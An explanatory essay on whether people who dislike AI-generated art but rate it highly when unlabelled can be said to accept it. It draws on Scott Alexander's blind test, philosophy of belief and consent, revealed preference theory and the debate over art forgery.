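# Public opinion on AI-generated art, and whether people who like it unknowingly can be said to accept it

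## What the dispute is about

AI-made art is pictures, music or writing made mainly by a generative model, usually from a person's written prompt. Image generators came close to the quality of photographs and human drawings in about 2022, and people have argued over them since. Many people say they dislike AI-made art, but some of them rate it well when nobody tells them that AI made it. The dispute is over whether those people can be said to accept it.

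The argument took its present form in November 2024, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* on Astral Codex Ten. He had asked about 11,000 readers to sort fifty pictures into human and AI work and to name a favourite. Among the 1,278 who gave AI art the lowest score on a five-point scale, the two most common favourites were both AI-made, as were half of the top ten.

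Ellsworth Toohey covered Alexander's test for the website Boing Boing under the title *AI art haters unknowingly prefer AI-generated works, according to test* (2024). The AI researcher David Dalrymple went further and wrote that "people who categorically dislike AI art are literally wrong". The journalist Max Read quoted that remark the same week to dispute it. Alexander was more careful. He wrote that people who loathed AI art "aren't necessarily deluded", since they might be tired of seeing bad pictures in the one recognisable style of OpenAI's generator DALL-E. He had kept that style out of the test.

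The opposite view is that liking a picture without knowing AI made it does not count as accepting AI art. The photographer Andy Day argues in Fstoppers' *Why It's Ok to Love Something, Discover It's AI* that there is "no hypocrisy" in turning against such a work after learning how it was made, because the person liked it in the mistaken belief that it came from human intention and effort.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

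A viewer in a test like Alexander's does not know the picture's *provenance*, meaning who or what made it, and how. For AI pictures, provenance covers two stages, training and generation.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method behind well-known generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Developers start with a large collection of captioned pictures. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy picture, the amount of noise added, and the caption converted into numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors. To generate a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided each time by the user's prompt, until a picture is left. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so a user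 can make dozens and keep the best.

In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026), Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, describes how a research team used AI to imitate the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. One prompt began "Impressionistic painting of simple wooden Valencian fishing boats in shallow water", then asked for large white sails and loose brushstrokes and named Sorolla. Including his name affects the image because the training data paired artists' names with their pictures. Sorolla died in 1923, but developers also train on living artists' work. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) describes the training material as large quantities of existing writings, photos, paintings and other works.

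How much the person contributes varies a lot. It can be one typed line, or a sketch beforehand and a long process of selection afterwards. Most of the AI pictures in Alexander's test came from just two of his readers, and Read remarks that if anyone involved was "good at art", it was those two. (Read does not in fact think the pictures were good.)

### What critics object to

People who dislike AI art may have any of several complaints in mind, and a blind test bears on them very unevenly.

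Liking AI art unknowingly bears most directly on complaints about how it looks. A friend of Alexander's, a digital artist who works under the name Ilzo, tried an early version of the test and picked out AI pictures that he had thought were well camouflaged. She said the details of one ruined gateway had no logic: the ornaments did not resemble anything, even a worn-down version of anything, and one column had a doorway for no reason while the other trailed off into half-finished arches. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a study of Chinese digital painters, reports from earlier research that other artists find AI pictures polished but emotionally hollow. Read calls them kitsch, made to please at a glance.

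A second group of critics would object to AI art even if the pictures were flawless. In May 2026 an amateur painter who writes the newsletter glasshalftrue told fellow artists that AI art had become technically good and that mocking it was no longer enough. A reader replied that looks had never been the point: "Art has meaning because someone made it." The queer, non-mainstream artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) also saw art as inseparable from the human process behind it.

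Several of the same interviewees also objected that developers train models on artists' work without consent. One compared this to tracing, the copying of another fan artist's drawing without permission or credit, which the fan art community forbids. Another thought that asking for consent would make the technology "a lot more ethical" but still worried about what people would do with the resulting models. Bara recounts that over 6,000 artists protested on these grounds when the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated works for more than $700,000 in early 2025. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) analyses a survey of about 250 artists, 81% of whom wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they train on.

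Another worry is lost work. In that survey, 61% of the artists agreed that AI models threaten art workers, but 46% called the models a positive development for art. Because these figures add up to more than 100%, some artists must hold both views. Writers have similar fears, and Bara cites a report in which more than half of the British novelists surveyed thought that AI could end their careers.

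Some people mainly object to the quantity of AI art. Ilzo complained that searches that used to turn up good pictures now require sifting through terrible ones. She compared this to a world where anyone can make a passable meal for five cents, so friends constantly invite you to dinner and serve you sweetened protein shake. Someone with this objection can love an occasional AI picture without changing their mind.

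The last common complaint is dishonesty. In July 2026 a photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China, gave first prize to a picture of three laughing sanitation workers. The organisers disqualified it within days, after a public outcry and an investigation that confirmed the use of AI, according to Digital Camera World's *How on earth did this obvious AI image get past the judges*. Cases like this also hurt artists who do not use AI. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments calling handmade comics machine-made, even though the artist publishes recordings of the drawing process.

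Some experimental evidence suggests that the moral complaints are separate from the complaint about looks. Bara and colleagues showed AI-generated pictures to 100 people and gave half of them a short explanation of training and prompting. Those who read it found the pictures no less attractive, but judged them less morally acceptable, especially where somebody stood to gain money or acclaim.

This matters for the 1,278 people in Alexander's test. He asked for their opinion of AI art "on a purely artistic level", leaving aside questions such as plagiarism. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who reanalysed his data in *Beauty Is Human*, point out that the survey did not separate views about quality from ethical concerns or from a preference for human authors. Someone who believes art needs a human author could honestly give AI art the lowest artistic score while thinking it looks wonderful.

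### Four things that get called acceptance

The word "acceptance" covers at least four different measurements:

- A *stated attitude* is what a person says about AI-made art as a category when asked.
- A *blind rating* is a rating or choice that a viewer makes with no information about who made the work.
- A *rating under a label* is a score for a work that comes with a named author, whether the label is true or false. The *label effect* is the change in ratings of the same work when only the stated author changes.
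- *Informed acceptance* is liking, choosing or tolerating a work while knowing that AI made it.

Suppose a pollster asks Marta about AI art, and she says she dislikes it. This is her stated attitude, and she is probably thinking of the pictures that clog her social media feeds.

A week later Marta scores some unlabelled pictures out of seven and gives a harbour at dusk a six. An AI made the picture, but nobody has mentioned AI, and she assumes a painter made it. That assumption is her *believed authorship*, which means a viewer's belief, right or wrong, about whether a person or an AI made a work. People who rate pictures blind almost always make some guess of this kind.

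If the picture of the harbour had been labelled "made by AI", Marta would have rated it five instead of six, a label effect of one point. She would still like the picture, though less, so it would be a mistake to call this rejection.

Finally, Marta knows for certain that AI made the harbour picture. She is happy to use it as free phone wallpaper, but she will not pay for a print and would be annoyed if it won a prize.

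Marta does not accept AI art as a category. She likes this example a great deal when she thinks a painter made it, and somewhat less when it is labelled as AI. She knowingly accepts AI art for some purposes and not for others. I think she can hold all four views without being confused or insincere. As Chen and colleagues put it, an opinion of AI art is a judgement about a category and does not commit a person to disliking every work in it.

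Researchers have trouble getting all of these answers from one person, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. They can show the labelled and unlabelled versions to different groups and compare averages. Or they can use a *reveal design*, in which people rate the picture blind, learn who the author is and then rate it again. Economists would also look at Marta's *revealed preference*, which is the preference an observer infers from what she chooses rather than what she says. What she knew matters here too. She chose the harbour as her favourite from the unlabelled set and also chose to leave the print in the shop, and an observer who saw only one of these choices would misjudge her preferences.

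### Three ways to mislead a viewer

Experimenters and pranksters often go beyond withholding authorship and use *deceptive labelling*, which means presenting a work so that viewers form a false belief about who made it. Deceptive labelling comes in three forms.

The first is a false human label. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, showed 65 people pairs of paintings, one labelled human-created and the other AI-generated. All the paintings were AI-made. The researchers swapped the labels between groups so that each painting appeared equally often under both, and they told participants the truth afterwards. They had a good scientific reason to lie. If the human label were on a real human painting, a difference in ratings might come from the label or from the painting. *Humans versus AI*, a 2023 experiment, used only AI-made paintings for much the same reason. Its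 researchers could not verify that a human set and an AI set were comparable without a separate study beforehand.

The second form is a false AI label. In May 2026 the pseudonymous artist SHL0MS posted part of a genuine Monet *Water Lilies* painting on X. He said he had just generated it with AI and asked people to explain in detail why it was inferior to a real Monet. Many did, one of them in more than 700 words (Fortune, 2026). In Sleek's *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*, the artist describes the episode as part of a performance art practice.

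The third is silence in a place, such as a museum, where viewers will assume that a person made the work. On 29 October 2025 a man who goes by Elias Marrow hung an AI-generated print of a schoolboy with an empty plate in the National Museum Cardiff, without the museum's permission. The card beside it gave his name, the title and a year, in Welsh and English. Nothing on it was false, but it did not mention AI. By Marrow's account a few hundred people saw the print before staff took it down. BBC's *Artist sneaks AI-generated print into museum gallery* quotes one visitor who was not fooled and wondered why "such a poor quality AI piece" was hanging there without an AI label. The case is also a slightly imperfect example of AI-made art, because Marrow told the BBC that he had sketched the image before using AI, which *Artificial installation* (Harris, 2025) also notes.

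Alexander's test takes none of these forms. He told readers at the start that some of the pictures were AI-made, asked them to guess which, and provided an answer key. Read complains that he rigged the test by leaving out pictures with the usual signs of AI. He did leave them out, as he explains in his write-up, and this made it harder to guess correctly. A reader could still finish the test believing that a person had painted an AI picture, but the reader had agreed to guess, and Alexander had said nothing false about who made it.

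## Does liking a work unknowingly count as accepting it?

Marta gave the harbour picture six out of seven while she believed that a painter had made it. Someone who wants to count her among the people who accept AI-made art could argue like this:

1. Marta liked this picture.
2. An AI made this picture.
3. So Marta liked an AI-made picture.
4. So Marta accepts AI-made art.

Lines 1 and 2 are the facts of the case, and line 3 follows from them whether or not Marta knows about line 2. Similarly, if she shakes hands with a dentist, she has shaken hands with a dentist even if she doesn't know his job. Her pleasure was real and the picture caused it, so she did like it, though opponents of AI art sometimes say she never really did. Nothing she learns later can change how she felt at the time.

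The argument fails at line 4, partly because that line generalizes from one picture to a whole category, as if enjoying *Carmen* once meant liking opera. More pictures would help with that problem. If Marta had loved forty AI-made pictures, she could hardly still say she dislikes how they look. But to accept AI-made art, she has to be content with it as AI-made art, and more blind ratings can't show that she is, because she would have loved all forty pictures believing that people painted them.

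### Liking something and liking it under a description

In Sophocles' play *Oedipus the King*, Oedipus has married Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. The same four-line argument can be made about him: (1) Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta; (2) Jocasta was his mother; (3) so Oedipus wanted to marry a woman who was his mother; (4) so Oedipus accepted marriage between mother and son. The third line is true, but the fourth is false. When Oedipus learns who Jocasta is, he puts out his own eyes, and nobody in the audience thinks he is being inconsistent.

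The philosopher W. V. Quine worked out the logic of such cases in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Consider his sentence "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a small sailing boat). The speaker may have a particular boat in mind, or may just want to stop being a person without a sloop. Quine calls these the relational and the notional sense of wanting, and separates them by where the words "there is" go:

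- Relational: there is an x such that x is a sloop and I want x.
- Notional: I wish that there were an x such that x is a sloop and I have x.

Quine then gives the example of Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that this man is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine concludes that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Both reports are true, but Ralph has not contradicted himself, because he has no single belief that one man both is and is not a spy.

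Marta is in much the same position as Ralph. She likes the harbour picture, which she thinks is a painter's work, and she dislikes AI-made pictures, though the harbour picture is one. Line 3 is a relational report that there is an AI-made picture Marta likes. Line 4 needs a notional report, such as "Marta is content that there should be an AI-made picture on her wall", in which "AI-made" is part of what Marta herself has in mind. The relational report can be true while the notional one is false.

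Quine wrote about belief, striving and wishing, and he expected the same to hold for hope, fear and surprise. Liking fits less well, because a person can like a shade of blue without having any particular thought about it. Accepting is closer to Quine's examples, because people accept money as a gift or as a loan, and someone who mistook a loan for a gift has not agreed to repay it.

A supporter could repair the argument by adding the premise that Marta would have liked the picture just as much if she had known AI made it. If so, she does accept this picture, at least as something to look at. But she never rated it with that knowledge, and her blind rating is only weak evidence of how she would have reacted. Someone who loves how a picture looks is more likely to keep liking it than someone who hated it from the start, but the rating doesn't show how much she would still like it.

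David Dalrymple remarked that people who categorically dislike AI art are "literally wrong". He is right about anyone who predicts that no AI picture could ever please them, but not about people who mean that they do not want such pictures, however pleasing.

### When a choice reveals a preference

An economist might reply that this argument relies too much on what Marta says about herself. People can state opinions without acting on them, so the picture she picks out of fifty may be better evidence than the opinion she gives a pollster.

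The strict version of this reply is revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Classical models work out a person's choices from their preferences. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts with the choices and treats a preference ranking as just a formal way of representing them. On this view, picking the harbour means that Marta prefers it, and she has no hidden preference that her choice could misrepresent.

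The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and later work that this leaves out people's motives. In one of his examples, a guest would happily take an apple from a full bowl but politely leaves the last one. Someone who recorded only the choices would conclude that the guest's preference between an apple and nothing had reversed, though the guest likes apples just as much in both cases.

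Another objection, about beliefs, matters more for blind tests. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011) that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs, so nobody can infer preferences from choices alone.

People's choices between unlabelled pictures may not show whether they care who made them. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between an AI-made picture of a harbour and a person's painting of an orchard. Both give the harbour six points out of ten for its looks and the orchard five, but Ana, unlike Ben, adds two points to any picture she believes a person made. She assumes people painted both, so she picks the harbour by eight to seven. Ben picks it by six to five. When they learn who made each picture, Ben stays with the harbour, but Ana's score for it falls to six and she switches to the orchard, which is still at seven. She switches because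 she has corrected a belief, not because her preferences have changed.

Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a preference, as economists use the word, ranks options by everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. In his example, Jack can't say whether he prefers two scoops of ice cream to one until he knows whether he has just eaten a large dinner and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. A blind score for a picture is a partial evaluation in Hausman's sense, because it covers only how the picture looks and whatever the viewer has assumed about the other things they consider relevant.

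Hausman's paper is partly a reply to Johanna Thoma, who defends a form of revealed preference theory. But her theory also has to take beliefs into account. If Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, nobody should predict that he will ask for more wasabi. Thoma therefore describes a person's options in a way that fits what the person believes about them. Under that rule, Marta chose a painter's picture of a harbour, so even a defender of the theory would have trouble using a blind test to show that she prefers AI-made pictures.

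The theory of choice allows her to care about how a picture was made. Sen makes a related point in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He argues that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that economists can fit this into a model of maximising behaviour if they give up some standard assumptions. Sen is writing about how people choose rather than how art is made, but if it can be rational to care who chose something, it is hard to see why it should be irrational to care who made it.

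### Whose judgement counts as informed

Economists who want to improve people's lives, and not just predict their purchases, have a further reason to separate choices from preferences. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two coincide when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they may differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because many workers wrongly think such shares are safer than a diversified fund.

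Blind tests meet this paper's standards rather well. Its warning signs include passive choice, complexity and consequences that arrive years later, and none of these applies to a person who looks at two pictures and picks one. As evidence about looks, Marta's rating is about as good as the child's choice of chocolate. It is poor evidence about AI-made art because she was misinformed, and Beshears and colleagues also mention misinformation as a cause of error.

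Beshears and colleagues discuss people who buy Coke even though they prefer the taste of Pepsi in a blind test. They are not so sure that these people really prefer Pepsi, which is what a believer in blind tests would conclude. They suggest that the purchase may be no problem if people feel good drinking Coke out of a Coke bottle. They are much more suspicious when marketing persuades investors to pay high fees for an index fund, since cheaper funds track the same index. A brand may well add to the pleasure of drinking a cola, but it does not add to an investor's returns.

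They also think that economists should pay some attention to what people say about their own preferences. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and it would be odd to work out what is good for them from their cigarette purchases alone. Self-reports can mislead, but so can behaviour, and a good account of a person should explain both. For Marta, that means explaining her six out of seven and also her statement that she dislikes AI art. Revealed preference theory in its strict form explains the first by throwing away the second. (When the sociologist Richard LaPiere caught American hotels contradicting themselves in the 1930s, by serving Chinese guests whom they said they would turn away, the staff at least could see whom they were serving.)

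In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi tests choices made in ignorance against a person's informed preferences, which are those the person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. He considers an actual preference mistaken if it disagrees with the informed one. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, which would cure him.

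If Marta would stop wanting the harbour print once she knew where it came from, then by Harsanyi's definition her blind preference is the mistaken one. People usually report such tests the other way round, treating the blind choice as the truth and the dislike as the error. If she would hang the print up anyway, her blind choice matched her informed preference.

The pleasure she took in the picture still counts for something. Harsanyi argues that a person's own informed preferences should decide how much weight to give pleasures that rest on false information. He presumes that people will give them less weight than pleasures based on the truth, because most people do not want to live in a fool's paradise. Someone might still give such a pleasure some weight, looking back fondly on an evening with the harbour picture while wishing that somebody had told her.

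Informed preferences would not necessarily support the critics' view. A "made by AI" label gives viewers very little information. The relevant facts might include that the person who made the picture spent two days sketching and selecting, or that the developer paid for the training pictures. Some viewers who dislike the label would be less troubled if they learned this, while others would like the picture less with every detail. Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, and his definition leaves open which facts are relevant. People who think only a picture's surface matters will say that Marta had all the relevant information when she looked at it. Whether they are right depends on whether a work's origin is part of its value.

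### Meat stock, fair-trade coffee and expensive wine

Food makes some of this easier to see, because few people have strong theories about soup.

Suppose a vegetarian enjoys a bowl of vegetable soup at a friend's house, then learns that the stock was made from chicken. If she had claimed that anything containing meat tastes revolting to her, she would have to take that back. But she has not accepted eating meat. Many vegetarians like the taste of bacon and avoid it because of what happens to the pig. If her friend said the soup proved that she does eat meat, she would have good reason to be angry with him, and she wouldn't need to change her diet.

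The second case is a man who pays extra for fair-trade coffee because he wants the growers to get a decent price. The packet is falsely labelled, and he has been drinking ordinary coffee for a year. Failing a blind tasting would not embarrass him, because he cares about what the growers are paid and never claimed that it changes the taste. His purchases show that he was willing to pay for fair trade, and it would be perverse to say he accepted ordinary coffee when he was paying extra to avoid it.

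The wine drinker is in a weaker position than the vegetarian and the coffee buyer. He says that expensive wine tastes better and that he can tell the price from a sip. Unlike them, he has made a claim about the wine itself, so tasting blind is a fair test of it. He fails that test when a friend pours the same wine from two bottles, tagged £6 and £60, and he calls the first thin and the second magnificent.

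If he said that he could *always* tell, one confident mistake proves him wrong, but if he said that he could usually tell, the friend needs to test him with more glasses. Someone who guesses at random between a cheap and an expensive wine ten times will get at least nine right in about one of every 93 such tests, so nine out of ten would be decent evidence of a real ability. A guesser would average five out of ten, though that score would not rule out a slight ability.

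He might then say that he enjoys knowing the wine is expensive. That could be true, and he would be like someone who enjoys drinking Coke from a Coke bottle. But this would be a new claim, made only after his first one failed.

Critics of AI art include people like all three. Someone who objects that developers used artists' work without permission resembles the coffee buyer. Someone who thinks pictures should come from people resembles the vegetarian, at least in caring about what a thing is made from or by. Someone who says "it's soulless, you can see it at a glance" is making the same kind of claim as the wine drinker. Many people make more than one of these objections, and a blind test will then refute only part of what they said.

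Andy Day's essay for Fstoppers describes how people shared photographs of the northern lights when they appeared unusually far south, and how AI-generated versions circulated among them. Day thinks the photographs represent an experience that people value, while the AI pictures represent nothing. A person who liked one of the fakes probably thought it was beautiful. They also thought somebody had stood in a field and seen the lights, and with a picture of this kind, that may be most of what they liked.

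### What deception does to agreement

Most of what philosophers and lawyers have written about acceptance under a false belief concerns consent, where the stakes are much higher than with a picture. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) describes the standard view that someone who agrees because of a lie about an important fact has not validly consented. For example, a person who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is trespassing, even though the owner opened the door. Sommers quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg on a person who mistakes arsenic for table salt and sprinkles it on scrambled eggs. That person chose to season the eggs but did not in any useful sense choose arsenic.

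Quine's distinction applies here too. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* discusses a case from the legal theorist Heidi Hurd in which Alice sleeps with a man she takes to be the film star Robert Redford. If she intended to sleep with that man, whoever he was, she did what she intended and consented to it. If she intended to sleep with Robert Redford, she did not do what she intended and did not consent. Hurd thinks most intentions are of the second kind, which depends on a description.

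That cannot mean every false belief cancels an agreement. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, draws the line at deal breakers, facts that would have made the person refuse. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, describe the more lenient view, held by many people, that misleading a sexual partner about, say, one's natural hair colour or occupation is only a minor wrong. While Dougherty asks whether the deception invalidated the agreement, *Not What I Agreed To* asks what the deceived person agreed to in the first place.

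The idea of a deal breaker suits Marta's case well because it makes acceptance depend on what she wants the picture for. She would knowingly use the harbour picture as free phone wallpaper, so AI authorship is not a deal breaker for that use. If somebody sent her the file without mentioning AI, she could reasonably say that she would have taken it anyway. But she would not knowingly pay for a print, so if a gallery sold her one as a painter's work, the sale would be poor evidence that she accepts AI art, however much she liked the print.

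Dougherty separates two kinds of theory about why consent fails, and they differ on whether it matters if a person was misled or simply guessed wrong. In what he calls duty-first theories, consent fails because the other party broke a duty, such as the duty not to lie. In awareness-first theories, it fails because the person did not know something she needed to know, so an innocent misunderstanding can have the same effect as a lie. Duty-first theories fit better with the common feeling that deceivers are worse than bystanders, but awareness-first theories seem the better model for the narrower question of whether Marta accepts AI art. The blame differs between a false label, a museum card that doesn't mention AI and her own bad guess, but all three leave her equally unaware of what she is looking at.

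Some survey evidence complicates this analogy. Sommers asked ordinary Americans about more than two dozen situations in which somebody agrees to something because of a lie, including surgery, medical research, police searches, contracts and sex. Large majorities said that the deceived person had consented. They did not say this about people who agreed under threat or while incapacitated. Respondents may have answered this way partly because they considered what the person wanted at that moment, given what she knew. By that everyday standard, Marta did accept the harbour picture, and someone who says so is using the word "accept" in an ordinary sense.

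Sommers also found that people are less forgiving of some lies than others, roughly in line with an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of the activity itself and lies about something incidental to it. People who disagree over AI art would apply this distinction to pictures differently, because some see the author as part of what a picture is and others see the author as incidental. Sommers also says that a survey can establish what people think consent is without settling what it ought to be.

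The comparison is limited because someone who consents waives a right, for example by letting a surgeon cut or a visitor come in. Marta waives no right when she enjoys a picture, and nobody needed her permission to show it to her. Even if her liking it counted as agreement in the everyday sense, she would be agreeing to very little.

### Which objections a blind rating can refute

Whether a blind rating embarrasses a critic depends on what the critic said. The table takes the common objections in turn.

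| Objection | Can a blind rating refute it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI art always looks bad." | Yes | One AI picture that the critic rates highly is a counterexample. |
| "I can always tell." | Yes, if the viewer also guesses who made the work | One confident wrong guess refutes "always". "Usually" takes many guesses. |
| "Most AI art looks bad." | Only with a representative sample | A set of hand-picked pictures shows how good the best ones are. |
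| "AI art leaves me cold." | In part | The viewer may be moved, but perhaps because she imagines a painter with something to express. |
| "Art needs a human author." | No | This is a view about what art is, and it allows that AI pictures can be beautiful. |
| "Developers trained on artists' work without consent." | No | The complaint is about what happened before the picture existed. |
| "It takes work away from artists." | No | A high rating makes the worry more serious, since a good substitute competes better. |
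| "It buries good pictures under bad ones." | No | The complaint is about quantity, and one good picture does not reduce the flood. |
| "People pass it off as human work." | No | If viewers cannot tell, passing it off is easier. |

Good results for AI in a blind test strengthen the complaints about lost work and dishonesty. An illustrator who fears for her income would be reassured if viewers hated every AI picture on sight. When they choose AI pictures as their favourites, she has more to worry about, and it would be strange to tell her that the result answers her objection.

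A blind rating can refute the objections that AI pictures are ugly and that they are obvious, both of which are common and often made with great confidence. A critic who has made both for years, and who then picks an AI picture as a favourite and credits it to a person, has been at least partly wrong and ought to admit it.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

The best argument for counting blind liking as acceptance starts with the reasons people give for disliking AI art. Tom, a hypothetical viewer, says he objects to AI pictures because they look dead. He sees an AI picture of a harbour without a label and admires the light on the water. A month later, having forgotten it, he sees it again with the label "made by AI" and finds the light flat and the boats lifeless. The picture is the same, so its looks cannot explain why his verdict changed, but the label can. Tom appears to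 dislike the label and to have been describing this, perhaps sincerely, as a dislike of the picture.

If so, a defender of AI art can argue that Tom's stated attitude deserves little weight, because the reason he gave for it was not his real one. On this argument, we should believe his blind rating instead, because it is the only judgement he has made on the grounds he says matter. The argument relies on Tom's own values, so it doesn't need to overrule them. It also applies to people who would judge a human picture the same way if it were falsely labelled as AI, as many did when SHL0MS posted his Monet.

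Harsanyi also helps the defender, because he excludes what he calls spurious preferences from informed preferences. Some of these come from self-deception. People pretend to have a preference because they think it is fashionable or sophisticated, and may end up convincing themselves that they have it. Disliking AI art is fashionable in some circles. If Tom picked up his dislike from friends who would think less of him for liking the harbour, Harsanyi would not treat it as a real preference.

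The defender can press further. Suppose Tom, shown the results, says his real objection is to the use of artists' work without consent. He never mentioned this before, and he has spent years listening to pirated music without thinking about the musicians. He seems to have started from his conclusion and to be looking for reasons to support it.

This is a serious charge, and it will be true of some people, but it shows less than it seems to because a person can misreport one reason and still have another that is sound. Suppose someone learns that a restaurant cheats its waiters out of their tips, and she starts telling friends that the food is terrible. A blind tasting would show that the food is fine, but she still has a good reason not to eat there. If a friend persuaded her that the soup was excellent, she would be wrong to conclude that she should go back.

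There are ordinary explanations for why people give the wrong reason. It is easier to point out faults in a picture than to explain why it should matter that nobody meant anything by it. People also answer the question they are asked, and Alexander's survey asked only for an artistic verdict. And a label sometimes makes people look more carefully. If Tom hears that AI made the harbour picture, checks the rigging and finds ropes that lead nowhere, he has noticed a real flaw that he missed the first time. The charge of rationalisation fits best when he names faults that are not there, or when he forgives the same faults in a picture by a person.

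Harsanyi's point about fashion also applies to praise for AI art, which is fashionable among some people who work in technology. Their enthusiasm could be as spurious as Tom's contempt. The defender also cannot assume that the blind rating expresses Tom's real preference. It does if Tom cares only about how the picture looks. If he also cares who made it, the blind rating leaves out something he wants to count, and his mistake was to describe his preference badly.

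A defender of AI art who catches Tom out has shown that Tom's opinions about how labelled pictures look are poor evidence of how they look, and Tom should stop telling people that he can see the deadness. His blind rating can't show whether he has some other objection, but other facts about him can. It would help to know whether he raised the objection before anyone tested him, and whether he ever gives anything up for it, for example by paying more for a picture by a person. It would also help to vary the thing he says he objects to. If his complaint is about consent, he should mind less when a developer has licensed every training picture. If he minds just as much, consent was probably not his reason either.

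## Whether a work's origin is a fair reason to dislike it

Tom thought less of the harbour picture once he learned that an AI had made it. Moral complaints aside, it is hard to say whether he was right to think the picture was worse when nothing in it had changed. Philosophers argued about this long before image generators existed, mostly over forged paintings, and the forger they discuss most is Han van Meegeren.

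### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Van Meegeren was a Dutch painter who tried to make his name after the First World War, but critics thought less of his talent than he did. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton describes van Meegeren's plan for revenge, which was to paint a fake Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it, and then announce that he had made it. They would have to admit either that they were fallible or that he ranked with Vermeer. He used badger-hair brushes to avoid leaving a modern bristle that could expose the forgery, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment, and worked out how to crack the paint convincingly.

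In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, declared *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". It was a fake by Han van Meegeren, and it made so much money that he kept quiet and painted others, more than a dozen in all. One reached the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him, but later tests on the lead and radium in the paint proved him right.

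Hardly anyone now calls the *Emmaus* a masterpiece, though it is the same painting that Bredius saw. Either its admirers were wrong then, or people are wrong now, or a painting's merit depends on more than how it looks.

### The case for judging by looks alone

Formalists hold that a picture's aesthetic merit depends only on what a viewer can perceive in it. On this view, who painted it and when may matter to historians and dealers, but does not affect how good it is. The writer Arthur Koestler argued on these grounds in 1965 that a buyer who prefers an inferior original to an excellent fake is at best confused and at worst a snob.

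The philosopher Alfred Lessing reached a similar conclusion that year in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* As Irvin (2007) explains in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Lessing held that a painting loses no aesthetic value by being a forgery, and that its real fault is a lack of originality. Vermeer's way of painting was new in the seventeenth century but not in the twentieth, so in his view the *Emmaus* added nothing to the history of art, however good it looked.

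If Lessing is right, Tom is mistaken to say that the harbour looks worse than it did last month. He can still call an AI picture unoriginal, and he would have a point about the imitation Sorolla. But a hobby painter who borrows Sorolla's style is no more original, so the complaint applies to imitations in general. It would not apply to an AI picture in a style nobody had seen before.

Irvin doubts that Lessing correctly explained what is wrong even with forgeries. Lessing thought forgeries lack integrity because their style does not fit their date. But if Georges Braque had passed off his own Cubist paintings as Picassos, they would have been forgeries in an up-to-date style. Many honest artists also borrow styles from earlier centuries.

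Some philosophers compromise by separating aesthetic value, which a viewer can judge by sight, from artistic value, which includes a work's place in history. Tom could then keep his first opinion of how the harbour picture looks and still rate it lower as art. This works only if knowing about a picture doesn't change how it looks, and both Nelson Goodman and Kendall Walton thought it does.

### How knowledge changes looking

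In *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman imagines a viewer who sees no difference between an original and a copy but knows from laboratory tests which is which. He thought this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference to her, because it gives her reason to think there is a difference to find. Looking at the two pictures now becomes practice for telling them apart later.

Building on a suggestion of Goodman's, Dutton argues that van Meegeren's fake Vermeer, the *Emmaus*, was plausible but had some features of van Meegeren's own, most obviously the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes, which do not appear in Vermeer. After experts accepted the painting, they came to expect those features in a Vermeer, so they could accept later fakes that strayed a little further each time. Dutton finds it hard to see how the later ones fooled anybody. Irvin adds that people now routinely notice the flaccid hands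 and inconsistent light, which viewers had little reason to look for when they took the fakes for Vermeers.

Goodman therefore gives Tom a good reason to look at the harbour again when he reads the label. But the label alone does not justify rating the harbour lower before he has found a flaw, and Goodman explicitly denied that forgeries must be worse than originals. A second look could improve Tom's opinion.

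Learning to see such things can take years. A commenter on the economist Scott Sumner's blog recalls Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, saying that forgeries from one's own time are hard to identify and those from decades ago are much easier. AI pictures that pass as human work today may also become easy to recognize. Many people already recognize the DALL-E style that Alexander kept out of his test.

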